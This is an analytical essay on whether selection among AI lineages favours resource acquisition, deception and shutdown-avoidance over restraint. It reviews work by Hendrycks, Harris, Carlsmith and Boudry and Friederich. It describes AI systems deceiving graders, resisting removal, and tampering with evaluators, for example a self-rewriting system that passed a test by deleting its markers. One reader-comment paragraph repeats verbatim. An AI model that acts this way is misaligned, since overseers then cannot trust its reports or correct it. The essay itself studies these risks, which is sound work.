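Companies compete, occasionally spin off others, and sometimes die, but a spin-off doesn't much resemble its parent, because much of a company's character comes from its senior people and chief executives "cannot divide themselves by fission". If resemblance fades after four generations, selection can accumulate over at most four generations. DNA has about one copying error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage lasts long enough to spread over 768 generations, and another gene can then build on it. Companies have had ten generations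 at most. Bankruptcy removes bad companies, but Yudkowsky compares this to short-lived stars disappearing from the night sky, since later stars don't inherit long life from the survivors.

He also applied the argument to tiny self-copying machines. If engineers encrypt a machine's building instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles all of them, copying errors produce broken machines instead of slightly different ones, which leaves almost no heritable variation for selection to act on. AI developers could protect one model's weights this way, but they can't keep the lineage from changing, because each new model is meant to differ from the last.

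On Yudkowsky's list of conditions for selection, AI lineages do better than companies on turnover and, within a generation, on copying. They do worse than bacteria on all the others. Twenty cycles of loose inheritance among ten lineages will not produce a complex new mechanism for evading human control. Yudkowsky estimates that selection among companies contributes a few bits, where one bit is enough to double the odds of something. A complex adaptation needs hundreds or thousands of bits, and human designers supply the rest.

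A reader commenting beneath the essay makes the natural reply that important results don't always need new complex structures. The reader's example is a population of self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them after a while. One mutant whose offspring lack the circuit could multiply without limit after a single step of selection.

The comment's example is a population of self-copying machines with a circuit that stops them after a while. One mutant whose offspring lack the circuit could multiply without limit after a single step of selection.

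The arithmetic supports this reply. Five bits are too few to build an eye, but they can turn odds of 1 to 32 into even odds. A language model already has the skills to hide a mistake or skip a request for permission, because its training data has many examples of people doing both. Selection only has to change how often the model uses them. Shifting the odds from 1 to 32 to even takes five cycles if restraint halves a lineage's growth and about 68 if restraint cuts growth by 5%, so the objection about too few rounds still has force when the reduction is small. The reply also doesn't address poor inheritance, since a shift that the next model doesn't inherit lasts only one cycle.

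AI development escapes two limits that Yudkowsky sees in biological evolution. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* points out that when snakes evolve a new venom, foxes and lions gain nothing from it, while a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. AI developers routinely copy each other's innovations, and they increasingly use AI systems as designers.

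### Successors by design

Harris replaced the random walk with a tree of programs because AI systems that design their successors can change too much in a single step for a random walk to describe. The tree never loops back, because the number of possible programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, and a line of self-designing systems will practically never arrive at the same one twice. Each program has one parent and any number of possible children.

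Two quantities govern movement through the tree. $Q_{mn}$ is the probability that program $n$, when it designs a successor, produces program $m$. People have no control over it, since it follows from how the program runs. $f_n$ is the growth factor of program $n$, the amount of compute that people allocate to its descendants. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, then

$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t)$$

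A program's own growth factor says little about its long-run success, because its descendants may be nothing like it. Harris measures that success with the lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program $n$, let $Z_n(s)$ be the total size of its descendants after $s$ generations, and take

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Over the very long run, selection favors the lineage with the highest average growth per generation (a geometric mean, since growth multiplies). Suppose Cedar's and Alder's lineages start with equal compute. Cedar's model triples its compute in the first generation, but each of its successors multiplies it by only 1.1, while Alder's line multiplies its compute by 1.2 in every generation. Alder's line overtakes Cedar's in the twelfth generation and eventually holds nearly all the compute. If restraint makes a system better at building sound successors, its lineage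 could trail in every early generation and still end up with most of the compute.

A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total already includes everything the descendant will produce. When all the exponents exist, Harris shows that the share of any branch whose exponent drops below the root's shrinks towards zero, however many descendants it has. Equal exponents don't guarantee survival either. In one of his examples, a line with a growth factor of 1 competes with a line whose growth factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The second line's handicap fades towards zero, but after twenty generations the line is 1/21 the size of its rival and still shrinking. If the handicap halved each generation instead, the line would settle at about 29% of its rival's size. A lineage whose restraint slows its growth less and less therefore survives only if the slowdown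 fades fast enough.

The simplest case in which fitness fails to rise is a tree without branches, where each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall to zero. Even a capable system might design a worse successor, because a temporarily worse design can be a necessary step towards a much better one.

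Harris shows that fitness does rise under a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit on the fitness that any program can reach, average fitness converges to that limit, and nearly all the compute ends up running programs close to it. This happens because a locked copy of a very fit program keeps growing at that program's rate, while programs outside the locked lines lose a share η of their offspring to locking in every generation, so the best locked lines outgrow them. A weaker condition, that each program has probability η of a child at least as fit as itself, guarantees only a minimum rate of long-run growth, and average fitness can oscillate forever.

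Locking is an extreme form of exact inheritance, and it lets competition have its full effect. A developer does something similar when it keeps a proven system in service while experimenting with successors. Whether people benefit depends on which traits accompany maximum fitness, because locking preserves the traits of the fastest-growing systems whether or not those include restraint. However, the model holds each program's fitness fixed, whereas in a real market an old system loses customers as better ones appear. It also leaves out merging and partial reuse of earlier systems, which are common in AI development.

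### How fast designed lineages adapt

Harris's theorems concern the very long run. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao ask how many generations adaptation takes. Each member of a lineage chooses one of two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds. Members who chose it reproduce and the others don't. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time it was wrong, so the best policy is to match the odds: if an action succeeds 60% of the time, 60% of members should choose it. When a lineage uses the proportion $f$ and the true probability is $p$, the growth it loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

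$$R = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the probability jumps from 40% to 60%, so lineages that keep the old proportion lose about 8% of their growth per generation. One member in ten thousand already has the new proportion. Lo and Zhao then quantify the three mechanisms their paper distinguishes. Under Darwinian adaptation, the proportions are fixed, and the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian adaptation, the poorly adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap each generation and passing the gain on. Under agent-directed adaptation, the poorly adapted lineage first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator keeps the best variant, and the lineage then learns as before.

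| Mechanism | Generations until 10% of the initial loss remains | Until 1% remains | Until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted lineage starts out very rare and has to grow before it affects the average. If the new proportion were absent at the start, selection could never produce it. Learning removes the delay caused by rarity. Each extra variant helps less than the last, because in this example no single attempt can close more than half the gap.

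The ranking holds only if learning is fast enough. In the example, it must close at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. At 1%, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations to remove 99% of the loss, which is longer than selection alone takes. This is because slow learning makes the two lineages more alike, which takes away the advantage that would have let the better one spread.

These speeds assume that the evaluator's target proportion is right. Lo and Zhao also consider a wrong target. The lineage approaches it exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and more variants speed this up. They illustrate this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code. One of its descendants got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

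The direction of value drift can come from how successors are designed, as well as from selection. If the tests that guide their design slightly favor less restraint, each new model shifts that way, and changes within a lineage are no longer random. A bias of half a typical random step per cycle lowers average restraint by 10 units in twenty cycles, about as much as selection did in the unlimited population when restraint carried a 5% disadvantage. This drift doesn't require rival lineages, so a sole developer would be just as exposed to it.

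Lo and Zhao are somewhat reassured by natural selection, because it depends on actual growth and not on the evaluator's scores. A lineage with the best proportion eventually outgrows one misdirected by the evaluator, although very slowly if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. But their model defines the best proportion as the one that produces the fastest growth. If less restrained systems grow faster, a developer that holds its models to a stricter standard is aiming at the "wrong" target, and the same feedback works against it.

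## Why selection might favour resource acquisition over restraint

A strict developer falls behind a lax one only if strictness slows growth. The worked examples assumed that it does, by 5% per unit of restraint. Hendrycks gives the fullest argument for this assumption, and he intends it to hold however future AI systems work. He points out that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and suggests that one might similarly predict which traits will spread among AI agents before knowing how engineers will build them.

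### Fewer limits, more options

In the paper's main scenario, companies give their agents a goal and some side-constraints. One company tells its agent not to break the law, another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, and a third accepts getting caught when the fine is smaller than the profit. Even if the looser agents break the law very rarely, they have all the strict agent's options plus a few more, so they do better whenever one of the extra options is profitable and equally well otherwise.

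A loose agent, one with fewer restraints, has a longer list of options than a strict agent, and the best option on a longer list is at least as good as the best on a shorter one. This has implications for growth only if two more assumptions hold. First, the agent has to choose well, because a loose agent that underestimates its chance of getting caught can end up worse off than a strict one. Second, other people have to treat both agents alike. If customers can tell them apart, they may trust the strict agent with work they would never give the loose one, and then the strict agent has the longer list. So the argument is strongest for conduct that outsiders can't observe, such as reading files without permission.

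Hendrycks names four traits that many separate AI lineages might develop because each helps a system spread: being useful, appearing useful, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. A model that knows more than its graders can appear useful without being useful, because graders reward answers they believe to be true, and so reward the model for telling them what they expect to hear. On shutdown, Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient. Operators will remove the first more readily. Suppose they retire 2% of the easily removed kind in each cycle and 1% of the embedded kind. If the two kinds start out equal in number and otherwise grow at the same rate, the embedded kind will be 66% more numerous after 50 cycles, even though no system resists shutdown.

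In this argument, "selfish" is a broad term that covers usefulness as well as deception. An AI that takes over somebody's job often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also lists helping people to build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret as an example of selfish behaviour. A model could do both while obeying every instruction and reporting every mistake, though both may well be bad for people in the long run. So even if selection favours AIs that are "selfish" in this broad sense, it doesn't follow that selection disfavours restraint.

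His historical evidence has a similar gap. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that people could read. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and nobody can read its reasons for a move. Large language models then developed abilities that their developers had neither planned nor noticed before release. At each step developers gave up transparency for performance, which is good evidence that competition can make them give up a safety property. But transparency is not the same as restraint, and Deep Blue was safe mainly because it could only play chess.

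### Altruism among copies, and towards people

Selection may not produce AIs that help people, even though animals often help each other at their own expense. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature and concludes that most of them would make AIs kind to other AIs rather than to people.

Kinship is the clearest case. A gazelle that shrieks at the sight of a lion draws attention to itself, but the herd it warns includes relatives that carry the same genes. Biologists express the condition as Hamilton's rule, by which selection favours helping when

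$$rB > C$$

Here $C$ is what the helper loses, $B$ is what the recipient gains, and $r$ is relatedness, a measure of how much more likely than chance the recipient is to share the helper's inherited traits. (Hendrycks states the rule backwards, requiring the cost-benefit ratio to be greater than relatedness, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Two copies of one model have a relatedness close to 1, so if one copy gives up 10 units of compute and the other gains 11, their lineage has a net gain. Between a model and a person $r$ is zero, so no benefit to the person can make up for even a small loss to the model. Kin selection among AIs would therefore produce something like nepotism. Hendrycks adds that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat people as people treat cows.

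Reciprocity doesn't require kinship. Vampire bats share blood with groupmates that failed to feed that night, and may need the same favour later. Helping can also benefit the helper through reputation, when third parties prefer to deal with those known to be helpful. In either case, the helper gains if the likely return is worth more than the help. People currently supply AI lineages with chips, electricity, customers and repairs, so a lineage that helps people can gain a great deal in return. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense while people can benefit AIs, but expects it to lapse once AIs are far more capable than people, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. His argument therefore applies to a later period, which begins when human rewards can no longer make restraint advantageous.

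Group selection favours cooperation when groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats. For it to protect people, mixed groups of people and AIs would have to outcompete groups made up only of AIs, which they can do only if the people contribute something. Loyalty within a group can also coexist with violence towards other groups, as it does in chimpanzees. These objections to relying on group selection seem premature, though, because the groups now competing over AI are companies and states, all run by people.

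Some hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. Hendrycks breaks this hope into three premises: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AIs apply them, and AIs that know them will act on them. He doubts all three. For example, an AI that concluded it should maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings might decide that AIs use space and energy more efficiently than people do. Under selection, any lineages that meet all three premises would also have to grow about as fast as those that don't, a requirement Hendrycks doesn't list.

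The same difficulty affects one of his own remedies, an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that removes immoral actions from those an agent is considering. Removing actions leaves the agent fewer options, and he concedes that such safeguards may face evolutionary pressure. A conscience would last under competition only if everyone had to install one or if customers insisted on it.

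### Hanson's frontier and Bostrom's mindless economy

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson made an argument of this kind about how civilisations would settle the galaxy, without assuming anything about what they wanted. Settlers send out "seeds" that grow into colonies around other stars, which then launch seeds of their own. Hanson argued that if nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, only colonists whose strategies sustain the highest average speed remain near the leading edge. A colony that spends resources on anything other than expansion falls behind, and so do its descendants. After enough generations, the frontier consists of colonists that behave as if speed were all that mattered, and they use up whatever resources make them faster.

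Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that some "personalities" might strip each new place as fast as possible while others might prefer sustainable development, and that the eventual mixture depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. In the familiar living world, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination at larger scales, which is why biologists can predict so much from physical limits and selection.

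One reply is that selection may have too few generations to take full effect. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. *Space races*, a later study of how fast a civilisation might spread, considers long-range settlement with few generations, and notes that competitive pressure within the civilisation might then lead to different strategies. The same question applies to AI lineages on a smaller scale. When restraint carried a 5% disadvantage, an unrestrained type took 90 cycles to grow from 1% of the population to half, so selection would be cut short if the market changed character after 30.

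In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more worried about what the competitors themselves might lose. If minds can be copied and edited like software, those that spend time on play, friendship or art may lose out to others that only work. Minds might also replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules, one at a time, until the economy is productive but has no conscious beings left in it. Bostrom thought preventing this might take worldwide coordination strong enough to change which traits succeed.

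Both arguments assume that a competitor must spend resources on its values while it competes. Hanson's colonists fall behind because they build the concert halls while they are still colonising.

### Acquiring first and spending later

A colonist that wants to fill galaxies with happy people can travel exactly as its rivals do and turn to that purpose when there is nothing left to claim. Until then, the purpose is only an instruction in the ship's memory, and it takes up almost no room compared with the star charts and engineering plans. If carrying it slowed the colonist by one part in a trillion, the colonist would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, a gap that light crosses in less than four days. Small delays also don't have unlimited time to add up, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

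Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the general principle its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims differ from what people want) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources that can serve any purpose, such as money or compute. The phrase comes from game theory. In a game where an extra move never does any harm, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then follow the second player's winning strategy.

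If the assumption held among AI lineages, a lineage that ultimately wants paper clips and one that ultimately wants to cure diseases would gather compute and customers in the same way and at the same speed. The covariance between growth and final aims in the Price equation would therefore be zero, and the average aim would change only by drift. Competition would still make every surviving lineage acquisitive. It would also favour patience, because a lineage that cares mostly about the present spends its resources sooner.

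Reinvesting all income gives a lineage only a small advantage over one that spends modestly on its values. Suppose two lineages start out equal. The first reinvests everything and grows by 20% a cycle, while the second spends 1% of its income on its values and grows by 19.8%. After 50 cycles, the first is 8.7% larger. If something instead reduced the second lineage's growth to 15%, the first would end up 8.4 times as large.

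| Share of income lost each cycle | Growth per cycle | Rival's size after 50 cycles, relative to this lineage | Cycles until the rival is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 20% | 1 | never |
| 1% | 19.8% | 1.087 | 416 |
| 10% | 18% | 2.3 | 41 |
| 25% | 15% | 8.4 | 16 |

Restraint reduces the growth factor by 0.17% per cycle in the 1% row and by 4.2% in the 25% row, which is close to the 5% in the earlier examples. In the twenty-cycle model, a 5% disadvantage lowered average restraint by 10.5 units. A 0.17% disadvantage would lower it by about 0.35 units, far less than the 4.5 units by which a single lineage typically wanders. Selection against goals that slow growth this little exists, but for practical purposes it is negligible compared with random variation.

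The table leaves out the risk that a lineage's aim changes while it waits. If an aim has no effect on conduct for 50 cycles, tests of conduct can't detect it, so developers can't correct it if it changes. Under a pure random walk, the aim would end up about seven typical steps from where it started, and the lineage would then spend its accumulated resources on something else. Error-correcting codes can keep a written instruction intact almost indefinitely, but the descendants also have to keep caring about it.

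In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai questioned whether people can copy an AI's strategy, since they care less about the distant future than they perhaps should. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano had a related worry that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

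Dai's deeper objection was that an AI that defers to its owner inherits the owner's mistakes. The owner may never approve a subtle plan because they don't understand it, whereas an AI with its own aims needs no approval. Christiano replied that the AI should do what its owner would want on reflection, such as gaining flexible influence that the owner continues to control, and that it would know as much about useful resources as any unaligned system. This answer depends on a training method that could produce such an AI. Without one, an AI can copy less of its rivals' strategy the more it asks before acting.

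### Limits that can't wait

The strategy-stealing reply is persuasive about what an AI system aims at, but much less so about what it refuses to do. A lineage can wait until it is rich to spend resources on its aims, but if it is committed to honesty, it has to be honest while it is getting rich. Restraint by definition means forgoing gains, so a restrained lineage can't copy every strategy its rivals use.

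Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates two problems that he thinks people too often confuse. In the first, competition makes everybody worse off, as in an arms race or Hanson's rush for the stars. All the competitors would prefer to slow down, so an enforceable agreement would solve the problem. In the second, good values are at a disadvantage even when no one is wasting anything. An agreement wouldn't help, because the side with the advantage has no reason to give it up.

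He lists several sources of such a disadvantage. An agent with moral rules won't lie or steal, even when its rival will. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which only one side objects to. Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans. Agents indifferent to whether their successors share their values don't need to use resources checking. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and agents that never stop to reflect may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

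Some of these cost little. The cost of a rule is roughly how often it gets in the way, multiplied by what breaking it would have earned. Suppose honesty costs an agent a sale in one job out of 200, and each lost sale would have added 40% to the income from that job. Honesty then costs 0.2% of income, a fifth of the cost in the table's 1% row. Restraint has to cost a quarter of all income to bring growth down from 20% to 15%. A rule against lying to customers probably wouldn't cost that much, but requiring a person to approve every step might in a business where speed matters, and so might refusing a whole line of profitable work.

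The average can mislead when a rule seldom applies but has a large effect when it does. If a lineage has the chance once in 50 cycles to double in size by taking over a rival's computers, and refuses, a competitor that accepts pulls ahead by a factor of two. That single refusal sets the lineage back as far as 416 cycles of spending 1% of income on good causes. Hendrycks's agents, which break the law only when they gain from it and no one will notice, fit this pattern. Such rare, large opportunities are also the least likely to appear in ordinary testing.

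Carlsmith's hardest case is agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants paper clips has a reason to save a galaxy for later, so a person could make a deal with it to stop burning galaxies for a little extra speed. Locusts don't value what such a deal would save. Carlsmith also suspects that selection pushes other agents to become more like locusts, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that values it as a means.

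How quickly the locust spreads depends heavily on the size of that edge. If it starts at 1% of the population and its only advantage is saving the 1% of income that its rival spends on values, it needs about 2,750 cycles to reach half, or nearly 700 years at four cycles a year. If its advantage comes instead from ignoring limits that hold its rivals to 15% growth, it needs 108 cycles, or 27 years. Over any period that people now plan for, the danger seems to depend more on what competitors are willing to do than on what they ultimately want, unless their goals also make them more willing to ignore such limits.

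After Carlsmith's talk, one questioner pointed out that either side can be at a disadvantage, since bad agents can also have scruples or vulnerable dependants. Carlsmith agreed that he was free to choose the rival against which good values do worst, which he called "a little cheat-sy", and took some hope from the possibility that real competition might never produce that rival. Another questioner asked about agents that are only partly locusts, which will come first. Carlsmith answered that the same reasoning applies to any gradient in that direction.

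A reader of the transcript disputed the size of the danger, arguing that places in space are so far apart and take so many resources to reach that whoever arrives first could probably defend a place with few resources. The reader put the chance of this at about 80%, and therefore estimated that letting locusts do as they please would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Others doubted that anyone can be so confident about wars in space, and the reader conceded that the most efficient structures might be easy targets. On Earth, if an AI lineage's customers and contracts are hard to take away, a faster rival gains mostly new business, and a restrained lineage can keep much of what it has.

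Another reader thought the dispute came from the word "values", which can mean either the strategies by which something survives and spreads, like an animal's instincts, or goals that have nothing to do with survival. Selection acts directly on the first kind and affects the second mainly through how much pursuing those goals hinders survival and spread. Restraint is closer to the first kind than its defenders would like, because it is a matter of how a system behaves every day.

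### Populations of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to run selection of this kind on small populations of language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play the donor game. In each round, one agent decides how much of its resources to give another, which receives twice that amount. All the agents gain if they all give, but each does best in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors could see some of the recipient's recent behaviour, so agents could benefit from a reputation for generosity. The experiment ran for ten generations. After each one, the more successful half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote strategies after seeing those of the survivors.

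Vallinder and Hughes's results depended heavily on the underlying model. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached much higher average scores than populations of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude's populations used this to score higher still, but the other two did not. Results also varied between runs of the same model. These models are now old, so the results shouldn't be used to rank current systems. But the game and the survival rule were identical in every population, so selection for high scores doesn't by itself determine whether generosity or meanness will spread.

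In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Players that scored well had more copies in the next generation. Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after any given round, partly so that the models couldn't rely on memorised answers.

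Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous in hostile settings. Anthropic's models were the most forgiving and were willing to cooperate again after being exploited. So a disposition that looks like restraint lost out, but only under some conditions. When a match is likely to end soon, players have little chance to repay cooperation or punish betrayal, and Hendrycks expects reciprocity to fail under that condition.

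Both experiments selected strategies for playing against other players, with no people in the game. They can show that selection sometimes preserves cooperation between AI agents, which Hendrycks never denied, but not whether it preserves restraint towards people, because an agent that cooperates reliably with other AI agents may still deceive a customer. Both studies also kept the underlying models fixed and varied only the mix of players or the strategies written in text. In a product, that corresponds to selection among prompts and agent set-ups.

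## How developers choose which models continue

In both experiments, a fixed rule determined which players had copies in the next generation, whereas people at an AI company decide which models to train further, release or withdraw. This developer selection is the most obvious problem for the evolutionary argument, because developers can refuse to build on a model whose behavior they dislike.

A cycle usually starts from a base model. The developer makes several candidates from it by varying the training examples, the grading or the length of training, then tests them for skill and conduct. Most candidates go no further. The developer may release a good one, release it with some abilities locked, train it more, or shelve it. In the next cycle, the survivors' weights become a starting point, their outputs become training examples, and other teams copy the methods that produced them. OpenAI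 writes in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, that it improved the model's alignment through changes at many stages, from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks, prompts that got earlier models to ignore their limits, to check that they fail on the new model. A developer that keeps its old tests holds each model to a fixed standard, which limits drift far better than comparing it only with its predecessor.

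Choosing among candidates can have a large effect. In the twenty-cycle model, competition lowered average restraint by 10.5 units. If a developer in that model trained two candidates per cycle, measured restraint perfectly, and always kept the more restrained one, the score would rise by an average of 0.56 units per cycle, or about 11 units over twenty cycles, enough to cancel the effect of competition. With ten candidates, the gain would be 1.54 units per cycle, or nearly 31 in all.

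No developer selects for restraint alone. If a developer keeps the most skilled of ten candidates, restraint changes only to the extent that it is correlated with skill. With a correlation of −0.2, which would be hard to notice among ten models, restraint falls by 0.2 × 1.54, or 0.31, per cycle. After twenty cycles it has fallen by 6.2 units, even without any rival developer. Developer selection is therefore a strong force, and its effect on restraint depends on what the developer selects for.

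### Breeding and wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, an article in Philosophical Studies, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich centre their reply to Hendrycks on this. They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argue that little follows from this because the conditions are minimal and very different processes meet them.

They sort these processes using what Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations calls a Darwinian space. Each evolving population is a point in this space, and each axis measures one way a population can resemble the textbook case of evolution. One axis is how faithfully traits copy. Another is whether only specialised parts reproduce, as egg and sperm cells do in animals. Others measure how smoothly fitness changes when the organism changes slightly, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.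 Many animal populations lie near the textbook case. Slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations, lie further out, and so do empires, which grow without having offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves but hardly vary.

AI systems are far from textbook Darwinian evolution, according to Boudry and Friederich. Companies borrow from each other, so lines of descent tangle, as they do among bacteria that swap genes. This copying weakens selection on restraint but doesn't stop it. New models also often arrive as large redesigns, whereas textbook evolution proceeds mostly by small variations. The difference Boudry and Friederich care about most is direction by intelligent agents. People can direct variation by deciding what to try, and selection by deciding what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection has greater consequences, because even random changes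 then add up to whatever the selector wanted.

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders' "methodical selection" to prepare readers for the idea of selection without anyone in charge. Evolution can occur under either kind of selection, as Hendrycks notes in an appendix and Boudry and Friederich accept, but the difference matters enormously for predicting which traits evolve. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to establish that selection will act on AI, then predicts its results from what blind selection does to wild animals.

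Dogs are their main example. Breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience. A dog that attacks people is often killed, or at least has no puppies. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are all present, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness. In the Price equation, breeders make the slope of growth against aggression negative. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist they quote, expected the same in machine learning, where a system that didn't do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out".

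Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. AI systems clearly met this criterion when Boudry and Friederich were writing, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that a domesticated system need not be safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

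Boudry and Friederich also respond to the worry that no single breeder controls a market. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit generated, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Some analysts now think its rules are excessive. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has so many uses and its engineers can't see how it works. They don't think either difference would produce selection for selfishness.

 

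Airline safety, though, improved because crashes are public, investigators establish their causes, and passengers can compare airlines' records. Few customers would learn that an AI agent had read files without permission.

Hendrycks anticipated the further objection that an AI system might understand how people select and hide the traits they select against. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system with that understanding would try to subvert its own domestication. But the argument risks being circular, because such a system is already selfish and its deceit can't explain how selection made it so. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, systems would have to become slightly more selfish in each of many generations without developers ever responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

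Boudry and Friederich's disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore conditional. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would "go feral", and many generations of competition for computing time and money could well produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich accept that an accident or a rogue actor might cause this. Even then, they doubt that selection would be blind, because highly intelligent systems would plan their own successors. That last point is weaker than the rest, since lineages that plan their successors would still grow at different rates, which is enough for selection to occur.

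### Selecting on what the tests measure

Boudry and Friederich mention that plant breeders who knew nothing about genes sometimes produced poisonous crops when a dormant gene became active again, as often happened with potatoes. They use the example to show that opacity in technology isn't new. It also shows the limit of their reply, because the breeders' complete control over which potatoes reproduced didn't protect them against a trait they weren't checking.

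AI developers test how candidate models behave, but a test score reflects both good conduct and the appearance of it. Suppose that true restraint has a variance of 1 among candidates, that skill at appearing restrained varies independently with a variance of 0.25, and that the score is the sum of the two. Keeping the highest scorer raises both in proportion to their variances, so a fifth of the improvement in the score is appearance. Most of the gain is real, but developers can't tell from the score how much.

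Harris proves a stronger result for the long run. Because people allocate the compute in his model, his AI systems are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's own test. He describes each program by a pair $(c, d)$, where $c$ is the underlying system and $d$ is its strategy for deceiving evaluators, and adds up what each contributes to fitness:

$$f(c,d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)$$

He assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither more nor less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. He also keeps the assumptions of η-locking and limited fitness, under which average fitness converges to its maximum. Write $f_C^*$ and $f_D^*$ for the highest contributions that capability and deception can reach. Then, as the generations pass,

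$$\langle f_C \rangle \to f_C^*, \qquad \langle f_D \rangle \to f_D^*$$

where the angle brackets mean the average over all running programs. The proof is short. Because the two parts evolve independently, any reachable capability can occur together with any reachable deception strategy, so the highest total fitness is $f_C^* + f_D^*$. Average fitness converges to that total. If average deception stayed below its own maximum, capability would have to exceed its maximum to make up the difference, which is impossible.

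Suppose capability contributes 1.4 to a program's growth factor in each cycle, and successfully deceiving the graders adds 0.1. Two equally capable programs, one honest and one deceptive, then grow by factors of 1.4 and 1.5. If they start with equal compute, the deceptive one has twice as much after ten cycles, even though the graders rewarded capability throughout.

The result doesn't require any system to be selfish at the start, or to want anything, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply. It does assume that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught and penalised every deceptive strategy, honesty would contribute the most to fitness, and the same theorem would make honesty universal. Harris also leaves out how people respond to what they observe, and Boudry and Friederich would fairly object that breeders do respond. Deceiving a grader is also a much narrower trait than a drive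 for dominance. A model that has learned to make poor work look finished can be a serious nuisance without any interest in power.

Harris's remedy is to take human judgement out of reproduction. If compute went to programs according to their performance on a well-defined computational task, selection would no longer favour programs that mislead human evaluators. He says this wouldn't end reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Lo and Zhao describe a capability evaluation of about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI in 2026. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, so agents can target automated graders too.

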